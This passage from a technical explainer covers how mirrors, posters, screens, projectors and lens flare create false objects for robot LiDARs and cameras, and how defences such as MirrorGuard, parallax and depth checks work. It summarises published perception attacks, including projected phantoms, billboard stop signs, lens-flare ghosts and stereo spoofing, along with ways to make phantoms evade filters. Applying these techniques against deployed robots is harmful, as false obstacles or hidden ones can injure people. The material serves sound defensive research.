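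To test the effect on driving, Bouferroum and colleagues used CARLA again, but this time they simulated the path of each reflected beam and let Autoware drive. Without MirrorGuard, the car stopped for the phantom in all 20 runs, ten at each of two mirror angles, each time for less than two seconds. With MirrorGuard, it did not stop in any of 20 runs. It also did not stop when the researchers left the mirror in place but switched off its reflections, which confirms that the reflections caused the stops. In five further runs without MirrorGuard, a second car followed the first and hit it every time. With MirrorGuard, the second car never hit the first. Nobody has yet repeated these drives with MirrorGuard on a real vehicle.

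### What MirrorGuard does not cover

MirrorGuard assumes that mirrors are flat and still, and that each beam reflects only once on its way to the object. Curved mirrors, moving mirrors like the one beside the wheelchair, and beams that bounce between two mirrors break these assumptions. MirrorGuard also cannot restore an object hidden by a mirror, such as a traffic cone, because the scan contains no points from that object.

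An attacker could also make the phantom brighter. Doubling its brightness reduced the share of phantom points that MirrorGuard removed to 89% in the real recordings and 82% in simulation. When run without its darkness tests, MirrorGuard removed 89% of phantom points in the recordings, whether they had their original brightness or were 100 times brighter.

Ordinary reflections from glass facades and wet roads remain an unsolved problem. MirrorGuard removed no points from the car's path in two public recordings of city driving, one of which included a row of shop fronts. This is encouraging, but the researchers have not tested the program specifically on either surface. Wrongly removing points matters most when a real person is near a phantom obstacle. In simulations of this, MirrorGuard removed up to 7.2% of the pedestrian's points.

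### A slow robot among permanent mirrors

The hospital robot could not use MirrorGuard without changes. The program looks for mirrors that have at least 80 LiDAR points on them, but a 2D LiDAR taking one reading per degree puts only about 28 on a 1 m wide mirror 2 m away. A single line of points also cannot show whether a surface is upright.

White walls are another difficulty. A wall reflected in a mirror with a reflectance of 0.9 appears 81% as bright as it does when scanned directly. MirrorGuard normally keeps a group of points if it is at least 60% as bright as the background, so it would probably keep the reflected wall. The version without the darkness tests would suit a hospital better.

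Because the robot moves slowly, it has more time to collect scans, and a sudden stop is much less dangerous at walking pace than in traffic. In the simulated drives, suspicious points reached Autoware 0.73 seconds after the scan. A car at 20 km/h travels about 4 m in that time, while a robot at 1 m/s travels 73 cm.

The main advantage indoors is that most mirrors stay in the same place. The software can find them once, during the survey of the building, and store them on the floor map. Yang and Wang developed a method for this on a robot with a 2D LiDAR and 16 sonar sensors:

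1. Build separate maps from the laser and the sonar. If the laser map gives a cell less than a 5% chance of being occupied and the sonar map gives it more than 95%, mark it as a possible mirror or window.
2. Look for gaps in the laser scan where the distance suddenly jumps by more than 1.5 m, and draw a line across each gap as a possible mirror.
3. Reflect the points behind the line back to the near side. If they match real objects there well enough, treat the line as a mirror.
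4. Track the mirror over several scans with a Kalman filter.
5. Correct the map by shortening every laser reading that passed through the mirror so that it ends at the mirror's surface.

The method relies on a visible frame, so it can miss a frameless mirror. The symmetry test in step 3 could also mistake a doorway for a mirror if the rooms on either side are mirror images. Sonar can distinguish a doorway from a mirror because it passes through an open doorway.

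Later methods use LiDARs that record two echoes from each pulse. One echo may come from the reflective surface and the other from an object further along the beam's path. *Mapping with Reflection* (2019) uses both echoes to find reflective panes, move reflected points back to their true positions, and keep points from real objects behind a window. *Detection and Utilization of Reflections in LiDAR Scans Through Plane Optimization* (2024) combines the panes from many scans into one map of reflective surfaces, which it uses to classify the points in every scan.

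A learned detector called ReAL might warn a robot with an ordinary 2D LiDAR of interference from reflective surfaces. It recognises the interference using a support vector machine, a standard classification method (Vanderbilt University, 2025). According to Bouferroum and colleagues, its developers tested it at short range in a laboratory, and it does not identify which points are false.

Once the mirrors are on the map, the hospital robot can ignore any laser reading whose line crosses a mirror and ends behind it. MirrorGuard uses the same line-of-sight test but must first find the mirror, which is difficult. The test depends on a good position estimate, because a heading error shifts the mirror's outline to one side, and the software may then discard readings from a real object next to the mirror. The planner should also treat the mirror as a wall, even when the live scan shows open floor.

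The map does not show the current position of a mirror that has moved since the survey, such as one on a wheeled stand or a cupboard door, so a bumper or sonar sensor is still useful. In lifts with mirrors on facing walls, laser pulses can bounce between the mirrors and create phantoms that a single-reflection method places incorrectly. A simple solution is to put a matt strip across the mirrors at the height of the robot's LiDAR.

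## Reflected objects taken for real targets

A matt strip at LiDAR height covers only part of a mirror, so the robot's camera still captures reflections in the rest. A reflected red cart looks like a real one in the image, and an object detector will usually label it as a red cart.

### Why a reflection passes for a real object

A reflection has the colours and proportions of the real object and moves when the object moves. The main visible difference is that left and right are reversed. *MirrorCalib* (2023) treats the reflected view as a flipped image from a virtual camera behind the mirror. The flip reverses any lettering on a cart, but a plain cart looks much the same either way. Engineers also often train detectors on flipped copies of images, so the flip may barely affect the confidence score.

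Stereo depth doesn't expose the reflection either. A stereo camera measures how far an object shifts between its left and right images. *Eye2Eye* (2025) gives the formula for this shift, called the disparity:

d = f·b/z

where f is the focal length in pixels, b is the distance between the two cameras and z is the distance to the object. For a reflection, z is the distance to the place behind the mirror where the object appears to be. With a focal length of 600 pixels and cameras 5 cm apart, the frame of a mirror 3 m away shifts by 10 pixels, and a reflected cart that appears 5 m away shifts by 6. A real cart 5 m away, behind an opening in the wall, would also shift by 6. In an example from *StereoPilot* (2025), a mirror's frame shifted by 11 pixels between the two views, while the reflection of a distant utility pole hardly moved.

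As a robot drives past a mirror, the reflection of a cart shifts against the mirror's frame just as a cart in the next room would shift against a window frame. A flat picture of a cart would stay fixed within its frame, so a parallax test can detect pictures but not reflections.

Some robots use a neural network to estimate depth from a single image, and these networks differ in how they handle mirrors. *EfficientDepth* (2025) is designed to estimate the distance of the reflected object, because this is useful for generating new views of a scene. In the paper's examples, Depth Anything V2 Large and Depth Pro instead estimate the distance of the mirror's surface. Karim, Samin and colleagues (2026), in *Less Than Meets the Eye*, tested twelve networks on 123 images of real mirrors. On average, the networks placed the nearest surface behind the glass in 36.9% of images.

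### From a reflected cart to a failed task

Suppose the hospital robot faces a wall 3 m ahead with a large mirror on it. The red cart is 1 m ahead and 3 m to the right, about 72° to the side and outside the camera's view. Its reflection appears 5 m ahead and 3 m to the right, only 31° to the side, so a camera with a 70° field of view captures it. The detector reports a red cart, the depth camera reports 5 m, and the software sets a goal 1 m short of the apparent cart, which places the goal 1 m behind the wall.

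What happens next depends on the map:

- If the map shows solid wall or unknown space there, the planner finds no route. The robot's usual recovery spin may bring the real cart into view, but this helps only if the software is still running the detector and can replace the goal.
- If there is another room behind the wall, the goal may be on free floor. The robot drives out through the door, enters that room and stops at the computed position. Nav2's default arrival test passes, and the robot reports success in a room with no cart.
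- If false readings have erased the mirror and the wall from the costmap, the robot may drive into the glass.

### Evidence from object-goal navigation

There is little direct evidence of these failures. The closest example is *GoalVLM* (James, Habel and colleagues, 2026), which simulated pairs of robots searching homes for named objects. A search succeeded if a robot stopped within 1 m of the object before the 500-step limit. The robots succeeded in 55.8% of 1,032 searches overall, but in only 47.6% of the 63 searches for a mirror.

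James and colleagues describe a typical failure in which the detector finds the mirror from a distance, but the reflected scene makes the depth readings ambiguous, and the software places the goal behind the wall. The robot then tries to reach the goal until it runs out of steps. The target here was the mirror, but the same depth error would affect an object reflected in it. James and colleagues also attribute some of the failures to missed detections. With 63 searches, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the lower success rate could be due to chance.

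Two earlier papers show learned agents heading for the reflected room. *Agent-Centric Relation Graph for Object Visual Navigation* (2021) describes an agent that found its target and a path to it in a mirror, and kept moving towards the glass. Hu et al. (2023) show two similar failures in *Building Category Graphs Representation with Spatial and Temporal Attention for Visual Navigation*. Both papers present these failures as illustrations and do not report how often they occurred. No published study appears to measure how often a real mobile robot pursues a reflection instead of its target.

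### Robot arms in front of mirrors

Much better measurements exist for robot arms. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) introduced RoboDojo-Mirror, a simulated benchmark that adds mirrors to existing manipulation tasks. The eight tasks are to cover blocks with cups, fold clothes, pick up objects, press a button a given number of times, insert tubes, rearrange a T-shaped object, stack blocks and stack bowls.

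The researchers tested five policies, the programs that choose the robot's actions. These policies included vision-language-action models and world action models, which also predict what the cameras will record next. The fifth was GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model that controlled the arms by calling motion tools. It received colour images but no depth readings.

Each policy attempted the same tasks in four scenes: without a mirror, with one upright mirror beside the workspace, with two upright mirrors at right angles, and with a mirrored tabletop. The objects and arms started in the same positions in every scene. GPT-6 Astra had 40 attempts per scene and the other policies had 120. The table gives the success rates and the average drop across the three mirror scenes.

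| Policy | No mirror | One mirror | Two mirrors | Mirrored tabletop | Average drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0% | 62.5% | 52.5% | 47.5% | 10.8 |
| VPP2 | 72.5% | 33.3% | 35.0% | 27.5% | 40.6 |
| WALL-OSS | 67.5% | 21.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 46.9 |
| Awomo-0.5 | 60.8% | 15.8% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 50.0 |
| Rex-M1 Preview | 66.7% | 15.8% | 10.0% | 4.2% | 56.7 |

GPT-6 Astra was the least affected and Rex-M1 Preview the most. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the table as a strict ranking, because the policies had different limits on how long they could run. GPT-6 Astra's average drop is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 20.0 points. GPT-6 Astra touched the mirrors more than any other policy, in 55% of attempts with one mirror and 85% with two, but it often still completed the task.

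### How much of the drop comes from reflections

An upright mirror is also an obstacle. To separate the effect of reflection from that of obstruction, Liu and colleagues replaced the mirrors with matt panels of the same size in the same positions and repeated the tests with WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5. The success rates with panels in the next table are calculated from the paper's counts of paired attempts that failed only with the mirror or only with the panel.

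| Policy and number of mirrors or panels | Neither | Matt panels | Mirrors |
|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS, one | 67.5% | 25.8% | 21.7% |
| Awomo-0.5, one | 60.8% | 23.3% | 15.8% |
| WALL-OSS, two | 67.5% | 34.2% | 15.0% |
| Awomo-0.5, two | 60.8% | 39.2% | 6.7% |

Most of the drop seen with one mirror also occurred with a plain panel. The reflections lowered success by only a further 4 points for WALL-OSS and 8 for Awomo-0.5. With two mirrors, the further drops were 19 and 33 points, respectively. The drops in the main results therefore overstate the effect of reflections alone, at least for these two policies.

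Liu and colleagues also looked at mirror-specific failures, in which the policy succeeded in the empty scene and with the panel but failed with the mirror. In 47 of these 77 failures, there was no recorded contact between the robot and either surface. The share ranged from 50% to 88%, depending on the policy and the number of mirrors. Collisions cannot explain these 47 failures, and the researchers suggest that the policies misjudged where the real objects were.

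In some other failures, the robot may have been reaching for the reflection. In pairs of attempts where it touched the surface in both conditions but failed only with two mirrors, it touched the mirrors for longer on average than the panels. With WALL-OSS, it touched the mirrors for an average of 44% of the attempt and the panels for 24%. With Awomo-0.5, the averages were 32% and 5%. These figures come from only six and seven pairs of attempts.

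The mirrored tabletop changes only the table's finish, so it adds no obstacle. In a separate test with three tasks, VPP2's success rate fell from 97.8% on the normal table to 4.4% on the mirrored one. In 95.6% of attempts on the mirrored table, its gripper closed on empty space and lifted at least once, which never happened on the normal table. This is strong evidence that the changed appearance disrupted VPP2's aim. But the test didn't include a different matt finish, so some of the effect may come from the table being unfamiliar rather than reflective.

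In another test, the robot had to push a T-shaped object away from a mirror. The object touched its own reflection, so the two looked like one larger shape. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 15 attempts. In one arrangement, VPP2 moved the object by less than 0.01 mm on average and hit the mirror about 12 times per attempt. When the researchers let the robot pass through the mirror, VPP2 succeeded in all five attempts, up from none in five. Covering the join between the object and its reflection with a matt patch did not help. Together, these results suggest that the mirror was mainly a physical obstacle here.

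Telling a policy about the mirror did not reliably help. In the block-covering task, the researchers hid the real blocks and cups from the main camera but left their reflections visible. WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 failed every attempt, with or without a written explanation of the mirror. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in one of five attempts without an explanation, in none with a short explanation, and in one with a detailed explanation.

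### What the arm tests say about navigation

Liu and colleagues also ran 240 trials with a real Franka arm, using two other policies on four tasks. With π0.5, success fell from 77.5% without a mirror to 52.5% with an upright mirror and 27.5% with a mirrored tabletop. With FastWAM, it fell from 60% to 30% and 10%. Each policy stacked blocks in eight of ten trials on the normal table and in none on the mirrored one. These trials had no matt panels for comparison, so they do not show how much of the drop with the upright mirror came from the physical obstacle rather than the reflection.

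All of these are tabletop manipulation tasks. They show that reflections can disrupt learned policies that turn camera images directly into actions, and a mobile robot with such a policy could have the same weakness. They do not show how often a robot would drive to a reflected cart. A mobile robot can park a few centimetres from its goal and still succeed, while an error of that size makes an arm miss a tube. The hospital robot also has a floor map and a LiDAR, and it can drive to a different viewpoint. But it may have to search a whole ward, where it can see the reflection long before the real cart.

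### What current models get wrong about mirrors

A robot might avoid these errors if a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, could recognise reflections and work out where the real objects are. Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Depth Lies*, tested this ability with MIRA-Bench, a set of 14,140 questions about 1,011 images from 525 scenes with mirrors, glass, water and other reflective surfaces. In the main test, the ten models received a colour image and a depth map with the reflective areas already marked, so they did not have to find those areas themselves.

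The best model overall, Gemini-3.8-Flash, answered 40.1% of questions correctly, compared with 90.7% for people who also had depth maps. The table shows results for some of the tasks. The best score for each task is the highest by any of the ten models.

| Task | Random guessing | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether an object appears directly, in a reflection or both | 12.3% | 37.4% | 92.3% |
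| Work out where a reflected object really is | 3.7% | 22.3% | 85.0% |
| Say whether an object is reachable | 33.3% | 66.9% | 94.4% |
| Choose the next movement | 16.7% | 39.6% | 94.9% |
| Say whether a movement risks a collision | 33.3% | 61.1% | 91.5% |

The movement questions are about how the camera should approach an object, or get a better view of an object that is visible in a mirror. Nine of the ten models did worse than random guessing on them. For three models, Yin and colleagues checked cases in which the model had correctly answered the related questions about an object's visibility and position. The models still got 41% to 57% of the questions about reaching or approaching that object wrong.

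Adding depth maps to plain colour images lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on collision risk from 52.6% to 36.0%, but raised its accuracy on reachability from 57.2% to 61.4%. In scenes without reflections, adding depth changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. People's overall accuracy rose from 85.0% to 90.7% with depth maps, which suggests that the maps contained useful information that the model could not interpret.

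MIRA-Bench uses still images, so a model cannot move the camera to check its answer. The ten models did not include GPT-6 Astra, which performed best with mirrors in the arm tests.

### Finding the mirror and correcting the depth

One defence is to find mirrors in the camera image and treat everything inside them as unreliable. Detection programs look for frames, abrupt changes at the edges, and objects that appear both inside and outside the suspected mirror. Windows, doors and framed pictures share some of these features, so they cause false detections.

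In *MVMD*, Shen, Wen and colleagues (2026) detect mirrors using three images taken from different positions. Their neural network compares how the scene inside a possible mirror changes between views with how the scene outside it changes, then looks for flipped copies of nearby objects. This improved the overlap between detected and real mirror areas by up to 11.1% compared with single-image methods. About half of the 3,181 images in their dataset are computer-generated, and they did not test the method on a robot.

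Once the software has found the mirror, it can correct the depth. *Reflection-aware Generative Novel View Synthesis* (2026) covers the mirror area before running a depth network. Without this step, one network showed the mirror as a hole, and two others showed it sometimes as a hole and sometimes as a flat surface. With the reflection covered, all three showed a flat surface, and the software could fit a plane to it. An earlier method, Mirror3D, estimates the mirror's plane from the colour image and the depth readings around the mirror, according to *Reflect3r* (2025).

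Correcting the depth restores the mirror to the costmap but does not remove the false target. If the detector still reports a cart inside the mirror area, the software places that cart on the surface of the glass, and the robot parks in front of the mirror. The software should also discard the detection or use it to estimate where the real cart is. Reflecting the cart's apparent position across the mirror's plane changes the estimate from 5 m ahead to 1 m ahead, still 3 m to the right. The robot can then turn and look for the real cart there.

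### Checking the goal against the map

The hospital robot can catch many reflected targets without recognising a mirror. Before accepting a detection, the software draws a line on the floor map from the camera to the detected object. If the line crosses a solid wall, the camera cannot have a direct view of the object. This check also catches reflections that place the goal on free floor in the next room, which a test for a blocked goal would miss.

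Rejecting objects that appear behind mapped walls requires an accurate position estimate and can miss a mirror on a wheeled stand, as with the laser check against mapped mirrors. The map must also distinguish solid walls from glass, or the software would reject a real cart behind a glass partition. A robot searching an unfamiliar home has no finished map to check against.

Requiring repeated detections is much less useful. James and colleagues' system needs at least two consecutive detections before it approaches an object, which helps filter out brief errors. But a reflection of a parked cart stays visible from frame to frame, so it easily passes this test.

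### Looking again from another place

Moving the camera helps only if the image changes differently from how it would if the camera were viewing a real scene through an opening. Karim and colleagues developed Intervene3D, a program that tests whether the camera is recording a real scene, a flat display, a mirror or a pane of glass. It predicts how the image would change in each case, chooses a movement that should distinguish between them, and compares the result with the predictions. If no available movement could distinguish between the remaining possibilities, it gives no answer.

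To detect mirrors, Karim and colleagues added a small light to a hand-held camera. A mirror reflects the light at a predictable place in the image, while an open doorway does not. The program identified the mirror correctly in 87.7% of 324 tests, which paired 27 image regions with each of twelve depth networks. When the movement was random rather than chosen, it was correct in only 33.3%. All the tests used a recording of one wall mirror, with printed markers to give the camera's exact position. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that the program cannot distinguish a mirror from an opening in video without a cue such as the light.

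A hospital robot could carry a similar light, but a camera beside the light would see its reflection in a flat mirror only if the mirror extended to the point directly opposite the robot. In the earlier example, the line to the reflected cart meets the wall 1.8 m to the robot's right. If the mirror starts 1 m to the right, the robot has to move at least 1 m in that direction before it can see its own light.

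## Pictures, screens and projections taken for real objects

A robot can mistake a poster of a cart on a ward wall for a real cart even when there is no cart in the building, whereas a reflection requires a real cart nearby. Screens and projectors can also show pictures that move, light up at night or appear for only half a second.

### Why a detector accepts a photograph

An object detector learns from photographs in which people have drawn boxes around objects and labelled them. Training adjusts the network until it gives a high score to the pattern of pixels inside each box. The training data contains no information about whether the object was solid. A photograph of a cart and a photograph of a poster of a cart can contain nearly the same pixels, so they can get nearly the same score.

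The size of the object in the image does not expose the poster either. An object of height H at distance Z has a height in the image of

h = f·H/Z

With a focal length of 600 pixels, a real cart 1.2 m tall at 6 m and a picture of it 60 cm tall at 3 m both appear 120 pixels tall in the camera image.

Some datasets distinguish depictions from real objects. Open Images, a large collection of labelled photographs from Google, marks the boxes that contain a drawing or other depiction. But these boxes also carry the ordinary class label, and a detector trained only on class labels learns to accept both. Its confidence score measures how well the pixels match a class, so a sharp advertising photograph may score higher than a real cart half hidden behind a bed.

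### From a picture to a failed task

Suppose a poster with the 60 cm picture of a red cart hangs on a wall 3 m in front of the hospital robot. The detector reports a red cart, and the depth camera correctly measures 3 m to the paper. The software sets a goal 1 m in front of the wall, the robot drives there, and Nav2's default arrival test passes.

The map check that catches many reflections does not catch a cart pictured on a wall, because the picture is on the wall's surface and the line from the robot to it crosses only open floor.

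Other kinds of picture can cause other failures:

| Picture | What a depth sensor measures | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Poster of a red cart | A flat wall at the correct distance | Wrong target: the robot parks in front of the poster |
| Person on a television | A flat screen, or nothing if the glass reflects the infrared light away | False stop: the robot waits for the person to move |
| Lit advertisement near a crossing | Often nothing, because it is out of range | Misread signal: the robot crosses on red |
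| Person projected onto the floor | Bare floor | False stop |

The hospital robot's costmap contains only laser and depth readings, which a projected image does not change. The robot would stop for the image only if its builder had added a rule to brake for any person the camera detects. Such a rule is sensible near patients, but it makes the robot vulnerable to pictures of people.

### The delivery robot in Tallinn

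At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light at the corner of Luise and Tehnika streets in Tallinn, Estonia. A city bus braked sharply, standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were hurt, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Estonian public broadcaster ERR. Kaper (2026) reports in *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* that the bus still hit the robot and that a camera on the bus recorded the collision. Starship Technologies developed and operated the robot, which carried deliveries for Bolt.

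The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, reports that Starship blamed night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement, and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals. The company routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated. A Chinese-language news item, 凤凰网's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026), adds that the advertisement was behind the traffic light and that Pepe Aaviksoo, Starship's chief operating officer, said the robot's light sensor had not worked properly.

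The company is the only source for this explanation. The register lists no regulator or court document for the case, and no official finding appears to be public. Nothing in the reports suggests an attack.

The explanation also leaves open what kind of error the robot made. At least three are possible:

- The detector took part of the advertisement for a green signal. This would be a picture taken for a real object.
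- Glare from the advertisement hid the red signal. The robot would then have crossed without a valid reading, and it should have treated the missing signal as red.
- The software read a green light meant for vehicles as the pedestrian signal. The detector would have been right about the light but wrong about whom it was for.

If the light sensor also failed, an ordinary sensor fault contributed to the accident. A better picture detector would prevent the system from mistaking a picture for a real object, but it would not prevent the sensor fault.

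Starship's explanation also covers only the signal. A robot that misreads a signal can still avoid an accident if it detects the approaching bus and waits, and the published accounts do not explain why this robot did not. The company has long known that reading signals is not enough. In The Guardian Nigeria's 2017 news story *Estonian robots headed for US must master crosswalks*, a Starship representative called intersections the main concern and gave the example of a car that may legally turn right on red, which the robot could not detect.

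The parties disagree about what happened afterwards. Loštšin (2026), in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, reported for ERR that the robot left before the police arrived. Tallinn Transport, the city's bus company, said that leaving the scene may be an offence. According to 凤凰网, Aaviksoo denied that the robot had fled and said it stayed for about ten minutes. Starship, citing the robot's data, said the robot spent several minutes at a safe spot beside the road, according to The Machine Record.

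One accident is not enough to estimate an error rate. estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership* gives company figures of 2,700 robots and 100,000 road crossings a day. At that rate, an error that happened once in a million crossings would happen about every ten days. The case also shows that a small, slow robot can injure people without touching them, since the reported injuries were to passengers who fell when the bus braked.

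### Projected phantoms

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) had produced similar errors on purpose six years earlier. Their paper, *Phantom of the ADAS*, describes tests of flat pictures on two driver-assistance systems: the Autopilot of a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, a camera unit that warns the driver but does not control the car.

In one test, the researchers projected an image of a pedestrian onto the road. The Tesla slowed from 18 to 14 mph. In another, they inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard, and the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. The Mobileye unit issued false notifications for projected road signs. An image had to appear for only about 0.42 seconds to affect the Tesla and an eighth of a second to affect the Mobileye. A car at 18 mph travels about 3.4 m in 0.42 seconds, and a driver could easily miss an image that brief.

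Projection works best in the dark because a projector can only add light. If street lamps give the road 20 lux and the projector adds 200 lux to the bright parts of the image, those parts are 11 times as bright as the rest. In daylight of 20,000 lux, the same projector makes them only 1% brighter, and the image disappears. A screen or billboard produces its own picture, so daylight affects it less.

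Nassi and colleagues suggest that the manufacturers chose to be cautious. If the camera detects a person and another sensor does not, braking unnecessarily is usually less dangerous than hitting someone. So adding a sensor does not stop phantom braking if the software brakes whenever any one sensor detects a person.

The researchers also built a detector for phantoms, called GhostBusters, which needs only a camera. Four small neural networks each examine one property of a detected road sign:

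- Context: whether the surroundings are a plausible place for a sign.
- Surface: whether the sign has the texture of a real one, or shows bricks or leaves through the picture.
- Light: whether its brightness is normal for a real sign.
- Depth: whether the pixels move between two successive frames as they would for a real sign.

Another network combines the four results. The combined detector had a true-positive rate of 99.4% with no false positives in the main test. Checking the properties separately makes the detector harder to fool, because a picture that passes one test may fail another. But the test used recorded images of road signs, not carts or people indoors, and the researchers did not measure how a car would drive with the detector installed. The results for the two commercial systems apply to the hardware and software of that time.

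### Light aimed into the camera

A false object can also form inside the camera. When a bright light shines into a lens, some of it bounces between the glass elements and produces faint spots, known as lens flare or ghosts. In *GhostImage*, Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) used a cheap projector to turn these ghosts into patterns that an image classifier took for objects. The bright light also made the camera's automatic exposure darken the rest of the scene, so the ghosts stood out more.

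"GhostImage: Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Image Classification Systems" describes an attack that shines a projector into a camera's lens, so that lens flare forms a false object, or ghost, in the image. The paper reports tests on three cameras, indoors and outdoors, with three image datasets. The attack's success rate reached 100% at some distances between projector and camera. However, the attack has to follow the camera as it moves, and the tests measured classification, not a robot's behaviour. A moving robot has an advantage because, when its camera turns, a ghost usually moves across the image differently from a real object. The ghost's position depends on the angle of the light and the centre of the lens.

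*DoubleStar* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2022) attacked stereo depth, which might otherwise seem a good defence against pictures. Two light sources produced beams or flare spots in both the left and right images. The software matched a spot from one source with a spot from the other and computed the distance to an object that wasn't there.

The stereo disparity formula given earlier shows how large the error can be. For a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels and lenses 5 cm apart, an object 15 m away shifts by 2 pixels between the two images. If the software wrongly matches two spots 10 pixels apart, it places an obstacle at 3 m.

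The attack worked on two commercial stereo cameras, the ZED and the Intel RealSense. It also made a commercial drone stop suddenly or drift away in flight. The false depth appeared at distances of up to 15 m at night and 8 m in daylight. Of the attacks described here, this one is the most relevant to mobile robots, because the false obstacle reached the drone's avoidance software and changed its flight. A robot that also has a LiDAR could compare its readings with the stereo depth, but it would still need a rule for handling disagreements.

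### A picture of an open road

A picture can also hide an obstacle. In a video from March 2025, the engineer Mark Rober put up a wall across a road and covered it with a picture of the road continuing behind it. A Tesla Model Y on Autopilot drove through the wall, while a car with LiDAR stopped. Critics objected that Rober had not used Tesla's more advanced driving software. Kyle Paul, another video maker, then repeated the test with that software. An older Model Y also failed to detect the wall, but a Cybertruck with a newer computer stopped.

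These were single demonstrations, so they give no failure rates. They suggest that newer camera-only software can sometimes recognise that a picture is flat, but they don't show which cue it used. The hospital robot would have no trouble with a printed wall, because its LiDAR would detect the paper like any other wall.

### The parallax test

Parallax is the shift of near objects against far ones when the observer moves. Suppose a person stands 3 m straight ahead of the robot, with a wall 5 m away in the same direction. The camera moves 0.5 m sideways and keeps facing the same way. The direction to the person changes by

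arctan(0.5/3) = 9.46°

and the direction to the point on the wall changes by

arctan(0.5/5) = 5.71°

The person therefore shifts by about 3.75° against the wall. In pixels, for a sideways step b and distances Z₁ and Z₂, the relative shift is

f·b·(1/Z₁ − 1/Z₂) = 600 × 0.5 × (1/3 − 1/5) = 40 pixels

Now suppose a flat screen 3 m away shows a still picture of the same person and wall. Every point of the picture is on the screen, so the person and the wall both shift by 100 pixels, and their relative shift is zero.

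If the screen is at an angle, different parts of it shift by different amounts. The software can allow for this because a single mapping, called a homography, describes how any flat surface changes between two views. Four pairs of matching points are enough to calculate it. The software matches perhaps 50 points on the object and its background, finds the homography that fits most of them, and measures how far the others are from their predicted positions. Nearly all the points in a picture fit to within a pixel or two, but in the real scene a homography that fits the wall misplaces points on the person by 40 pixels.

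Most wheeled robots can't move sideways, but driving forward also lets them tell a real scene from a flat screen. If a robot drives forward 0.5 m, a real person who was 3 m away appears 20% larger, and a wall that was 5 m away appears 11% larger. On a flat screen that was 3 m away, the person and the wall both appear 20% larger.

Television complicates the test because footage from a moving camera has its own parallax. The software has to check that the shift matches the robot's movement and ends when the robot stops. Intervene3D (Karim and colleagues), described earlier, makes this kind of comparison. A real person walking during the test can also produce a misleading shift, so the robot may need to move a second time.

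### Depth, size and surroundings

A robot with a depth camera can test for flatness without moving. It fits a plane to the depth points inside the detector's bounding box and measures how far they scatter from it. If the depth error is about 2 cm at 3 m, a person at that distance is easy to tell from a flat picture because a body is much deeper than 2 cm.

A supply cart is harder to distinguish from a picture of one because its front panel may also be flat. The software should therefore also check how far the object stands out from the wall around it. The front of a real cart might stand out 60 cm, while a poster is flush with the wall. A cardboard figure or a screen on a stand would pass this check but fail the flatness test.

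The measured distance also gives the object's real size:

H = h·Z/f = 120 × 3/600 = 0.6 m

The pictured cart is half as tall as a real one, and the software can reject it. A life-size picture passes.

A robot can also check where an object meets the floor. If the camera is 1 m above a level floor, an object standing 3 m away should meet the floor 200 pixels below the horizon in the image. If the bottom of the pictured cart is 50 cm above the floor, it appears only 100 pixels below the horizon, where a cart standing 6 m away would meet the floor. A real 1.2 m cart would also appear 120 pixels tall at 6 m. A single colour image of the poster is therefore consistent with a real cart 6 m away, but the depth reading of 3 m is not.

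How the robot should use these checks depends on the consequences of a mistake. If it mistakes a real cart for a picture, it wastes some time looking for another, but if it mistakes a real person for a picture, it may hit them. A failed flatness test is therefore a good reason to look again before accepting a goal, but not a good reason to drive through a detected person. The robot can slow down and approach until its LiDAR or bumper would reliably detect a solid body.

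### Where the checks fail

Parallax decreases quickly with distance. The next table gives the shift of an object relative to a background 2 m behind it, using the same camera and 0.5 m step.

| Distance to the object | Shift against the background |
|---|---|
| 3 m | 40 pixels |
| 10 m | 5 pixels |
| 20 m | 1.4 pixels |
| 30 m | 0.6 pixels |

Matching errors of a pixel or two are common, so the parallax test is little use at 20 m or more unless the background is much further away or the robot moves further. Most depth cameras have a range well short of 20 m. In 2021, a Tesla owner posted a video in which the car repeatedly mistook the Moon for a yellow traffic light. A short movement could not have distinguished them, because neither the Moon nor a distant traffic light shifts much in the image.

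Traffic lights are difficult even at close range. A real signal and a coloured circle in an advertisement are both flat, glowing discs, so a flatness test would reject both. The relevant cues are colour and position. A robot can check position by storing each signal on its map and ignoring lights elsewhere in the image.

That check needs an accurate heading. With the same focal length, a signal lamp 20 cm across on the far side of a 15 m road is 8 pixels wide. A heading error of 2° shifts its expected position by 21 pixels, more than two lamp widths. A search area wide enough to allow for this error may also include an advertisement behind the signal or a light for other traffic. This calculation does not use the specifications of Starship's robots, but it shows why a lit background and closely aligned signals could be difficult for a small camera. Watching whether the traffic has stopped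 provides separate evidence.

Reflections in real mirrors also pass the parallax and stereo depth tests, as described earlier.

### When the score is wrong

A July 2026 study of object-goal navigation found that some recorded failures were scoring errors. In some cases, the robot had found a valid television that was missing from the annotations.

These errors arise because the simulator scores a search by comparing the robot's final position with a list of objects that people labelled in advance, rather than by checking the final image. If a room contains two televisions and the list includes only one, a robot that stops beside the other gets no credit. If a robot is credited with 550 successes in 1,000 searches, but 45 of the 450 recorded failures ended beside a valid but unlisted object, its true success rate is 59.5%, not 55%.

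Missing labels also make false targets hard to count. A robot that stops beside an unlabeled television and one that stops beside a poster of a television can both be recorded as announcing arrival with no labeled television in range. Researchers have to look at the final camera images to tell the two cases apart. An automatic flatness test would not reliably distinguish them, because a real television is flat too.

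## Patches, textures and signs designed to mislead learned policies

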